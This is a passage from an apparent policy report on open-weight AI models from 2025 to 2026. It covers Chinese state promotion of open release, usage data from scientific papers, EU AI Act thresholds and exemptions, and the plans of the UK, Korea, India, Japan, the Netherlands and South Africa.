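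Chinese companies have also helped interpretability researchers abroad by publishing their weights. In April 2025 the American company Goodfire released sparse autoencoders it had trained on DeepSeek-R1, so others could study the internal features of a reasoning model. Goodfire could not have done this with OpenAI's o1 unless OpenAI had given it access.

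## China, 2025 to 2026: open release as state policy

Chinese officials were promoting open-source AI long before DeepSeek published R1. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, made open source one of four principles in its national AI plan, and the five-year plan of 2021 encouraged companies to publish software code and hardware designs. Neither document dealt with the weights of large language models. Between July 2025 and November 2026, Chinese leaders made the release of model weights part of both industrial policy and diplomacy. They use the term "open source" for almost any downloadable model, so much of what they promote is only open-weight.

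### What the documents ask for

The World AI Conference in Shanghai published an action plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), the official English text, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". The plan is more a diplomatic offer to other countries than a programme for Chinese agencies. It proposes cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms for sharing, and safety guidelines for the people who run them. It also favours the free movement of non-sensitive technical resources, which leaves each government to decide what to hold back. The plan has no budget and does not require anyone to publish anything.

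A month later the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which matter more inside China. Such opinions instruct ministries and provincial governments. They do not bind companies as a statute would, but local officials have to show that they are acting on them. The main aim is to spread AI through the economy, with targets of more than 70 per cent uptake of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

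One paragraph of the State Council's opinions covers open source. Officials are to support communities where developers share models, tools and datasets, and to reward contributors. The State Council encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and teachers' professional records. It also wants China to develop open-source projects and tools with international influence, though companies may still keep their weights private.

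The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, presents openness partly as foreign policy. Economic Daily's *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026) quotes the plan's aim of a global "open ecosystem" for AI, based on equality, mutual trust, diversity and shared benefit, under a governance framework that many countries join. The AI Plus opinions contain nearly the same wording. An open ecosystem could mean trade, common standards or access to online services, so the wording does not commit anyone to releasing weights.

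President Xi Jinping backed the policy at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Zhang, Zhou and Shao (2026) report in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之一* that he put openness first among four proposals for governing AI and called for encouraging open source. China issued further documents there, including an action plan on AI cooperation and development.

The 18-point initiative of November 2026 is the only one of these documents devoted to open AI. *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕 达成多项成果共识* (Tang, 2026) gives the initiative's title, roughly "Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open AI", and lists its four themes as development, security, dialogue and inclusion. The initiative starts from the concern that computing power, data and skilled people are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Cailianshe, a Chinese financial news service, reported on 4 November, the day of its release, that it calls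 on countries to share pools of computing power and high-quality datasets, set up a seed fund for open-source work, and help developing countries adapt open models to local needs.

The World Internet Conference released the initiative at its annual summit in Wuzhen, near Shanghai. The conference is based in Beijing and has been an international organisation since 2022. Its page on the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) lists the conference's six founders: the mobile industry association GSMA, two Chinese internet bodies, Alibaba, Tencent and a laboratory in Zhejiang province. Alibaba, Tencent and the laboratory all publish open models, so they would gain from the initiative. The conference's secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, is a former deputy head of China's internet regulator.

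The initiative is therefore close to Chinese policy but is not a Chinese government order. Shanghai's internet regulator circulated the 18 points on 9 November through its account, Wangxin Shanghai. Neither Tang nor Cailianshe mentions signatory governments, a sum for the seed fund or any means of enforcement. The initiative calls for help from governments, but no government appears obliged to provide it.

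### Computing, capital and electricity

The Chinese state supports open developers mostly through measures that help AI companies in general. Several cities issue computing vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for rented chips. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers. At $2.35 an hour, the lowest H100 price in the American comparison above, that sum would pay for about 36 million GPU-hours, nearly 13 times what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. But the city divides the vouchers among many companies, including some that build applications on other developers' models.

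State investors also buy shares in developers. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) for the whole industry. In March 2025, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI. An open developer earns nothing when somebody else hosts its model. Equity investment can make up for that missing revenue for years, though it can also do so for a closed developer with few customers.

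Chinese energy policy gives data centres a large supply of new power, which the American plan mainly promises. China added about 357 gigawatts of solar and wind capacity in 2024. Since 2022 a national programme has steered data centres towards western and northern provinces with cheap electricity, and the AI Plus opinions call for officials to plan computing, data, power and networks together.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. The discount depends on a company's choice of hardware, so developers of closed models can claim it as easily as developers of open ones.

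University credit for open-source work is one of the few instruments aimed directly at open source, and it costs little. A student could earn credit for improving a training library or cleaning a dataset, and a lecturer could cite the same work when seeking promotion. This could increase the number of people who maintain the tools around a frontier model, though it would not pay for the model itself. The State Council only encourages universities to give this credit, so the effect depends on how many change their rules.

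In developing countries, Chinese officials promote open models as a cheaper way to get AI. *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (2026), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's main journal, argues that small companies there cannot afford to train a model from scratch or to keep paying a closed provider's fees for long. It also accuses unnamed countries of trying to monopolise chips and some companies of shutting out whole regions through their terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic do exclude mainland China.

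The affordability argument has some support. In Uganda, a former Google scientist, Ernest Mwebaze, built Sunflower, a system that advises farmers on weather and crops in local languages. According to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026), he chose Alibaba's Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise. One project selected by a state news agency is weak evidence of how common such uses are. Users who download weights must also pay for chips and electricity, which is presumably why the Wuzhen initiative includes a call for shared computing.

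China may gain more from open models at home than abroad, by using them in its factories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap models speed up the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and robotics, which produces specialised data that American companies cannot easily obtain. Chinese industry could then benefit even if closed American models kept scoring higher on benchmarks. That benefit depends on the data reaching someone who trains models, but a factory that runs a private copy does not need to send its data to the developer.

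### Rules on risk

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, the official guidance of September 2025, warns that flaws in an open model can spread to systems built on it, and that open release can help criminals train malicious models. It also covers misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. NTIA examined similar concerns in 2024. The framework does not set a capability level above which developers should keep their weights private.

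China's binding rules on generative AI, the 2023 measures, deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the measures placed less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and a provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. These duties apply to running a service, so it is doubtful that they cover a company that only uploads weights to a foreign site.

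In practice, the rules still affect the published weights. Most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China, and they train its model to avoid politically forbidden answers. The published weights retain the effects of that training unless a downloader removes them, as Perplexity did with R1. Chinese regulators have considerable influence over how a published model answers political questions but, so far, much less over whether it can help someone attack a computer network.

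No Chinese rule appears to require a capability test before a company publishes weights, or to forbid publication if the company finds a dangerous capability. Z.AI followed its own procedure when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. The government could still stop a release, since it has wide powers over technology exports and close relations with the companies. Such an intervention would probably not be public.

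Leaders have begun to mention openness and control together. At Wuzhen, Premier Li Qiang called for encouraging open source and preventing technology from escaping control, and opposed what he called a "digital iron curtain", according to World Journal's *烏鎮互聯網峰會開幕 李強反對「數位鐵幕」提4大倡議* (2026). Wang Jian, who directs the Zhejiang laboratory, warned more directly that open source does not mean an absence of limits, and that the open-source community has yet to find the balance between sharing and preventing harm, according to Economic Daily. Neither Li nor Wang proposed a specific limit.

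### How widely people use the models

Chinese officials usually measure success in downloads. Zhang and colleagues put worldwide downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion in July 2026, and Economic Daily repeated the figure in November. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, claimed more than 4 billion for Qwen, along with over 330,000 models that other people had derived from it. These numbers indicate wide distribution, but they don't measure how many people use the models, because automated systems may download the same files thousands of times and many derivatives have no users.

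Scientific papers provide better evidence, since researchers normally name the models they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21.3 million full-text articles for model names. The main difficulty was distinguishing use from mere mention, and models from other things with the same names, such as gene families and constellations. Dunivin trained classifiers for both tasks on examples labelled by a DeepSeek model, after checking that model's labels against 150 passages labelled by hand. The classifier for use was right 89 per cent of the time. Another classifier removed authors' disclosures that they had used a chatbot to help write the paper.

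This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin separated those that used one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, from those that used several. Researchers who use one family have usually picked it as a tool, while those who use several are often comparing models and deliberately include both open and closed ones. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026.

| Model family | Developer | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
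|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | OpenAI, US | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta, US | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, China | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google, US | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral AI, France | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, US | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Any open-weight family | | 44.0% | 87.2% |

Among papers that used a single model family, GPT's share was 80.9 per cent in 2023 and had since fallen by almost half. Chinese models, mostly Qwen, accounted for about 61 per cent of the open-weight choices in 2026. Llama had peaked at 12 per cent in 2025. Researchers were turning to Chinese open models in particular, while interest in the main Western ones declined.

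Dunivin examined 48,129 single-family papers for which he knew the country of the first or last author's institution. The share using open-weight models rose by 23.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, and papers from Chinese institutions contributed 10.2 of those points. After adjusting for date and field, he estimated that 37.1 per cent of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0 and 18.5 per cent respectively.

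Dunivin concludes that a commitment to openness does not explain the pattern, because researchers who valued openness for itself should also have chosen Llama or Mistral more often. This argument is persuasive, but access probably matters too. A researcher in Beijing cannot easily buy OpenAI's service, can get technical help with Qwen in Chinese, and may work at a university that already hosts Qwen. Dunivin cannot separate these influences from price or quality.

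The figures by country are less certain than the overall trend. Dunivin could identify a country for 82 per cent of papers using a closed family but only 66 per cent of those using an open one, and for fewer than 40 per cent of the Qwen papers from 2026. This helps explain why open-weight use in 2026 was 35.8 per cent in the smaller sample, not 44.0. Many of the papers with no identified country have authors with Chinese names, so the sample may understate how much of Qwen's use is Chinese. Even so, the rise from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent among papers with no visible Chinese link shows that people outside China use the models too.

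### Strategy or business

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that Beijing was behind this spread. In Finding 4 of their report, they call open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". The committees' chairmen cite the State Council's wish for "international influence" and state academy researchers who described a strategy of cheap exports and products that are hard to switch away from. They add that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses while charging very low prices. They compare the result to Huawei's network equipment, which became expensive to remove once American carriers depended on it.

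The evidence that the Chinese state encourages open release is strong, but it does not show that the state decides which models companies publish. Seeking international influence is a common aim of industrial policy. The American plan expresses the hope that American open models will become global standards, and few people would infer from this that the White House directed OpenAI to release gpt-oss. The academy researchers' account shows that some people close to the government see openness as a way to create dependence, but companies may have had their own reasons for releasing models.

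The order of events suggests that commercial reasons explain these releases better than state policy does. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023 and DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, both before the AI Plus opinions. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that open models would fall behind closed ones. Baidu then published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success had drawn users and attention away from it. Competition explains Li's reversal better than government support for open source, which already existed when he was defending closed models.

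DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 why the company releases its models openly. He said that a closed model offers only brief protection from rivals, and that publishing earns respect and helps attract talented staff. Liang's hedge fund, not the state, was paying for DeepSeek's research at the time. He also said that money had never been a problem for the company, but the American ban on advanced chips was.

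A chip shortage gives companies another reason to publish their weights. A closed developer has to run its model for every customer, and the chips it uses to answer prompts are unavailable for training. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its API in February 2025 because it lacked server capacity. If it publishes the weights, a cloud company in Virginia can serve users on Nvidia chips that DeepSeek cannot buy. The pressure to publish may grow, since Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the US Commerce Department announced a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad.

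Publishing a model's weights also helps developers reach foreign customers who do not want to send their data to China, because those customers can run the model themselves. But the developer gives up much of the income from them and needs another way to earn money. Alibaba can sell cloud services to people who adopt Qwen. Smaller companies have no such business, so state support probably matters most to them. Zhipu lost about 4.7 billion yuan in a year, according to a headline on Sina. Losses alone are weak evidence of state direction, since American developers also lose money with private backing, but state investors may let a company like Zhipu continue for longer.

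*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes the committees' finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an online service. Subsidies could explain part of the gap, but so could smaller models, thinner margins and competition among hosts, since any company can offer the same open model. The comparison does not cover customers who run the models on their own chips.

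Someone who has downloaded Qwen can keep running it if relations with China break down. But they depend on Alibaba for the next version, and replacing a model inside a complicated product takes work. This dependence is weaker than dependence on a closed provider and easier to end than the Huawei comparison suggests, if a good alternative exists.

There are signs that Chinese companies stop releasing strong models when keeping them closed pays better, which would suggest that publication is not mainly a state strategy. Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025, without publishing the weights, while continuing to release smaller models. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required very large commercial products to display the model's name. The House committees report that newer Chinese licences require some large users to negotiate a separate agreement. The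 companies seem to be seeking revenue after using open releases to gain users.

The retreat is only partial. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as the largest open model by number of parameters. Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which was strong enough at cyberattacks to alarm American officials. State encouragement may be one reason companies have not closed more of their models. Competition may be another, since a developer that stops publishing models can lose users to one that continues.

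Government policy could also change. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials could enforce such a limit on an online service by blocking foreign accounts, but they could not confine published weights to one country. They would have to stop the company from publishing the weights at all, which would also deny Chinese users the open version.

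## Europe, the United Kingdom and other countries, 2025 to 2026

In the European Union, a developer's legal duties depend partly on whether its model is open. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, wherever their developers are based. Uploading weights to a public site for download in Europe normally counts as putting the model on the EU market. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

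### What open developers are excused from

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- Keep technical documentation that regulators can request.
- Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

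The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for developers who build on their models. Those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. The exemption mostly reduces paperwork, which matters more to a small research group than to a large company such as Alibaba.

Lawmakers reasoned that a developer who publishes weights, architecture and instructions has already been fairly transparent. They kept the other two duties because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains, an open release need not reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. The Act requires only a summary of the training data, so it does not meet Schneier's objection that a model without its training data is not really open source.

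On 29 August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent binding requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed training summary and had not joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Open developers were not exempt from the summary requirement.

### What counts as open

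The Act's definition of an open model falls between open-weight and open-source AI. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July, anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limits, but can withhold the training data and code.

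Many well-known open-weight licences fail the Commission's test. A developer loses the exemption by limiting the model to research, or by requiring companies with more than a certain number of users to obtain a separate licence. Meta's Llama licence sets this threshold at 700 million monthly users. Newer Chinese licences that require some large users to negotiate a separate agreement would probably fail too.

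The Commission is more lenient about restrictions made for safety. A licence may restrict dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups, and a developer may verify users' identities before they download the model. The Open Source Initiative would reject any restriction on use because it requires a licence to permit use for any purpose.

A developer can still earn money from an open model by selling optional support or a premium version, but it may not charge for commercial use of the model itself or offer the model only on its own website with advertising. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as charging, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure.

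### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties cover open-source models.

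Recital 104 gives the principle that being transparent does not make a dangerous model safe. *Recital 112*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, adds that early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because safety measures may be harder to apply after release. Early notice is the only measure in the European and Asian plans and laws described here that directly addresses the fact that nobody can recall published weights.

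The Act does not require official approval before release, so a developer could notify the Commission and publish soon afterwards if it judged that it had met its other duties. The Commission may order a recall from the market, but a recall would not remove private copies. Some of the first requests for information covered how developers monitor models after release, and a developer of open-weight models would have little to report.

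Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which makes another allowance for open weights. Signatories need not protect a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can already download. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one for a similar reason.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the threshold

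DeepSeek published V4-Pro in April 2026, and NVIDIA (2026) lists the model's licence as MIT, which allows use, modification and redistribution for any purpose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes the architecture, and the weights are on Hugging Face. DeepSeek sells access to its models, but customers can use the weights without paying. V4-Pro therefore appears to pass the Commission's test of openness, so DeepSeek's duties for the model depend on how much computation it used for training.

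For ordinary language models, the Commission accepts the rule of thumb that gave the estimate for V3, six operations per parameter per token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This figure is 3 per cent below the threshold, but it covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, while the Commission also counts later training. About 3 × 10^23 more operations would put V4-Pro above the threshold, which would take about 207,000 GPU-hours at the rate assumed earlier for an H100. DeepSeek reported using 147,000 GPU-hours to turn V3 into R1, and V4's later training was probably more extensive.

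In the later training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used distillation to combine them into one. The Commission says a provider need not count the computation used to train "parent" models for distillation. DeepSeek could therefore argue that only the combining stage of this later training counts, whereas a company that trained one model directly for the same skills would have to count all of its later training.

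V4-Pro could fall on either side of the threshold. The Commission also accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 per cent, a margin ten times V4-Pro's distance from the threshold. Below the threshold, DeepSeek must have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Above it, DeepSeek must also provide the documentation, appoint a European representative and meet every duty for systemic-risk models.

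The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. That may be difficult for open models, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones available. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. On a strict reading, V4-Pro might not match them, even though it is much more capable than any model available when lawmakers agreed the Act.

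Technical progress will make the threshold less useful. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that training computation may quickly become a poor measure of risk. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A Commission spokesperson acknowledged to the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models probably exceed the threshold already, and that DeepSeek has reached frontier capabilities with less computation. He said the threshold should change over time and that officials should also use tests of capability.

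### Who answers for a modified copy

The Commission normally treats a person who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, whereas SB 1047 set a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million. For V4-Pro, a third is about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly as much as V3's entire pre-training, and would cost about $5.3 million on H100s rented at $2.35 an hour each.

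The Commission accepts that almost no one who fine-tunes a model will reach that level. Universities and small companies can therefore adapt open models without taking on a developer's duties. Someone who removes a model's safeguards also avoids those duties, because this takes a tiny fraction of that computation. The original developer of a systemic-risk model should presumably anticipate such changes when it assesses the risk. If the model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, no one has that duty under the rules for general-purpose models.

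Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Act's open-source exemption does not cover banned practices, so the ban can also apply to the small image generators behind the best-documented harm in NTIA's review.

### The EU's action plans

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, published on 9 April 2025, covers open models much more briefly than the Act. It states that open-source approaches help European developers share knowledge and adapt models to particular uses. None of its actions on computing, data, business adoption or skills is specific to open models.

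Most of the new money is for computing. The Commission planned to connect 13 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that also provide data and technical help, and to give start-ups and small companies priority access. The largest of these computers have up to 25,000 advanced chips. If those chips were H100s, a developer with sole use of them could complete V4-Pro's pre-training in about 11 days. Many researchers and companies share the machines, but the centres still offer computing time to developers of open models, which the American plan left mainly to private donors and a future rental market.

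The Commission also proposed up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each, using €20 billion in combined public and private investment. It had selected 19 AI factories by October 2025. It missed its target of opening the official gigafactory competition by the end of that year because governments first had to amend the rules of the EU's supercomputing body. According to *AI Continent Action Plan*, a timeline by the digital-policy think tank Open Future, European organisations must lead the gigafactory consortia but can import the chips.

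Getting permits for a new data centre in Europe often takes more than four years. The Commission proposed simpler permits for projects that meet standards for energy and water efficiency, with the aim of at least tripling data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The American permitting order has no such efficiency condition. The Commission's proposal would need legislation and would help builders of large data centres more directly than developers who rent computing power.

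The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 pays more attention to open models. It encourages public bodies to buy European AI, particularly open-source products. According to Open Future, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued when presenting the strategy that Europe should prioritise its own open-source solutions. The strategy also announced a competition for developers of open frontier models, who could win free time on EU supercomputers. A winning model might well exceed 10^25 operations, in which case its developer would lose the exemption for open models.

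The Commission had promised in the AI Continent plan to make the Act easier to follow, especially for small companies. The resulting amendments delayed the rules on high-risk systems to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products and to December 2027 for others, such as those used in hiring. They left the exemption in Article 53 unchanged. Developers of open models benefit mainly because their customers have longer to prepare.

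### The United Kingdom

The UK government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, on 13 January 2025 and agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations. None concerns the publication of model weights. The closest is a proposal for officials to share open-source tools and case studies through an "AI Knowledge Hub", so that public bodies can reuse each other's software.

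To reduce Britain's dependence on foreign AI, Clifford proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, which would invest in companies and give the country a stake in frontier development. A successful British company could meet that aim with a closed model. In 2025 ministers also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models are closed.

Open models later received a little support when Meta gave $1 million for a fellowship that places engineers in government for a year to build open-source AI tools. The fellowship helps departments gain the skills to run models themselves, but also encourages them to build on the products of one American company.

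The plan addresses the shortage of power mainly through AI growth zones, where data centres get easier planning approval and help with grid connections. The government named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first zone, and had added sites in north-east England, Wales and Scotland by January 2026. Data centres in zones in some areas with surplus power will get cheaper electricity from April 2027. The largest discount, up to £24 per megawatt-hour, will be in Scotland.

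Clifford also recommended expanding the public computing available to researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, became fully operational in July 2025. A team using the whole machine would need about seven weeks to match V4-Pro's pre-training. By January 2026 the government counted 38 of the 50 recommendations as met, although most of the growth zones still had to be built.

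No UK law requires developers to test a model before publishing its weights. AISI, a government institute, tests frontier models when companies agree and can study an open-weight model once it is public, but it cannot stop a release.

### South Korea, India and Japan

South Korea links open weights most closely to national independence. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build Korean foundation models and gave them computing power, data or help with hiring. The teams were expected to release their models openly, and all five had published weights by early 2026. A presidential committee made the project part of the national AI action plan, which it drafted in December 2025 and finalized early the next year.

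Officials removed Naver, one of Korea's largest technology companies, from the project in January 2026. It had used a freely available image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the judges decided that its model was not independent enough. Korea's government was therefore paying for the experience of training a model from scratch, which an open foreign model could not provide.

In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply Korea with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for the government. Officials plan a national computing centre in the south-west, where solar and wind power are plentiful. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks. The act has no general exemption for open models, but V4-Pro's pre-training used less than a tenth of that amount of computation.

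India's main programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years. In its announcement, the cabinet called for Indian models but did not mention open weights. The government subsidises more than 38,000 chips and quotes a price of about 65 rupees an hour, which varies by type of chip. At that price, the 1.44 million GPU-hours in the earlier American example would cost about $1 million, compared with $3.4 million at the cheapest American rate.

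Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up, received 4,096 H100s for six months under the mission. Running them continuously would provide about 18 million GPU-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. Sarvam published the weights of two models in March 2026, so the subsidy produced open releases even though the cabinet had not asked for them. The mission has no energy programme of its own. The 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a long tax holiday for using Indian data centres. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and developers do not need permission to publish weights.

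Japan's cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. The plan promotes domestic models and trustworthy AI but appears to set no general policy on publishing weights. Other programmes have done more for openness, such as LLM-jp, a project led by the National Institute of Informatics. It publishes training data and code along with its models, so researchers can study how the models were developed.

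Japanese officials also want to build data centres near available power instead of always bringing power to existing computing hubs. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it has no penalties. A developer that tested a model before release would mostly be following guidance.

### The Netherlands and South Africa

The Dutch strategy, *Choosing AI for Everyone*, came out in November 2026, and one of its central aims is to reduce dependence on foreign technology companies. IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) reports that the €120 million will go to a European AI project from 2027. The government will also plan an AI factory in Groningen, estimate the country's computing needs, create a marketplace for reusable AI components, and consider a national AI safety institute. The article does not mention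 any measure on open-weight models.

The marketplace could include open models, but the strategy's aims do not require them. GPT-NL, an earlier publicly funded Dutch language model, shows another way to gain independence. Its developers planned to charge commercial users and share revenue with publishers who supplied training text. These terms keep control in the Netherlands, but a model offered under them would not qualify as open under the AI Act.

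South Africa has only started work on its plan. In a speech on 20 November 2026, President Cyril Ramaphosa promised a plan within 90 days, so it is due around 18 February 2027. ITWeb reports that it has four priorities: better public services, investment in computing, local AI capabilities and preparation for risks. Ramaphosa wants to use renewable energy to attract data centres and sell computing services abroad.

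Open weights could help with the third priority, which according to iAfrica includes access to frontier models for universities, researchers and start-ups. Ramaphosa has not said whether he means open models or subsidised access to closed ones. He has called for safeguards and independent evaluation of advanced AI, but has not said what a developer would have to do before release. The government withdrew an earlier draft AI policy in April after readers found that it cited nonexistent research.

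### Does a downloaded model reduce dependence?

Officials in several of these countries argue that open models make them less dependent on foreign suppliers. The argument is strongest for continuity of access, since a ministry with its own copy of a model can keep using it even if a foreign government orders the developer to cut off the country. Teams can also adapt open models to local languages, as Ernest Mwebaze did in Uganda with Qwen.

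The objection is that the original developer still controls later versions, and can stop publishing them or release them under a more restrictive licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 denied rights to companies and individuals based in the EU, despite Llama's reputation for openness. The foreign developer also chose the training data, so a model may reflect censorship by the developer's government or contain flaws that local engineers do not find.

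Models described as "domestic" can still depend on a foreign developer. ELYZA, a Japanese company, built one of its best-known models on Llama 3.1, and Japan's Digital Agency later included it among the domestic models that civil servants would try out. ELYZA did its own Japanese training, but it had no say in how Meta built Llama 3.1 or whether Meta would publish a successor. Korean officials would probably have excluded such a model from their programme, given how they treated Naver.

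How much this dependence matters depends on how current a model must be. A government that lost access to new DeepSeek models could train V4-Pro on another trillion tokens for about $480,000, renting H100s at $2.35 an hour. This might keep the model useful for translation or office work for years, but it would still fall behind new frontier models, and that gap would matter much more for cyber defence.

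Training a successor from scratch would take more than money for chips. Pre-training V4-Pro would cost about $16 million at the same rental price, which any of these governments could afford. A new team would also need the data and engineers, and would have to repeat many of the experiments DeepSeek used to learn which methods work. Open-source AI would help more than weights alone, but most plans reward a national developer for producing a model, whether or not others could reproduce it.

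Countries that download open weights still depend on foreign hardware. The Korean and Indian models mostly run on American-designed Nvidia chips, and Europe's gigafactories can import their chips. Open weights therefore protect a country well against losing a service it already uses, but much less against falling behind. Keeping up requires a continuing supply of people, chips and research money, which few of these countries can fund alone at the scale of the largest American companies.

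The table compares the national and EU measures. Only the EU and Korea have binding safety duties that apply specifically to very large models, and neither requires a developer to get approval before publishing weights.

| Plan or programme | Date | Stance on open weights | Main instrument | Energy and computing | Safeguard before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | In force August 2024 | Fewer paperwork duties if the licence is open | Regulation and fines | Not covered by the open-model rules | Risk assessment and mitigation above 10^25 operations |
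| EU AI Continent Action Plan | April 2025 | Brief praise, no specific action | Public computing and investment | AI factories, gigafactories, simpler permits for efficient data centres | None of its own; the AI Act applies |
| EU Apply AI Strategy | October 2025 | Favours European open-source AI | Procurement and a competition for open models | Free supercomputer time for winners | None of its own; the AI Act applies |
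| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan | January 2025 | No policy on weights; shares open-source tools | Investment and public computing | Growth zones, with cheaper power in some areas | Voluntary testing by AISI |
| South Korea's AI action plan | Draft December 2025, settled early 2026 | Supports open release of Korean models | Competition with state-funded computing | National computing centre near solar and wind power | Separate law: risk duties for certain models from 10^26 operations |
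| IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | Silent, but has funded open models | Subsidised chips | More than 38,000 chips; no energy programme | Voluntary guidelines |
| Japan's AI Basic Plan | December 2025 | No general policy apparent | Support for domestic models | Data centres near available power | Guidance without penalties |
| Dutch *Choosing AI for Everyone* | November 2026 | No measure reported | €120 million for a European project | Groningen AI factory; estimate of computing needs | AI Act; possible safety institute |
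| South Africa's AI action plan | Due February 2027 | Undecided | Team led by the Presidency | Renewable power to attract data centres | Independent evaluation promised, no details |

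## 2026: US safety testing exempts open models while Chinese models spread

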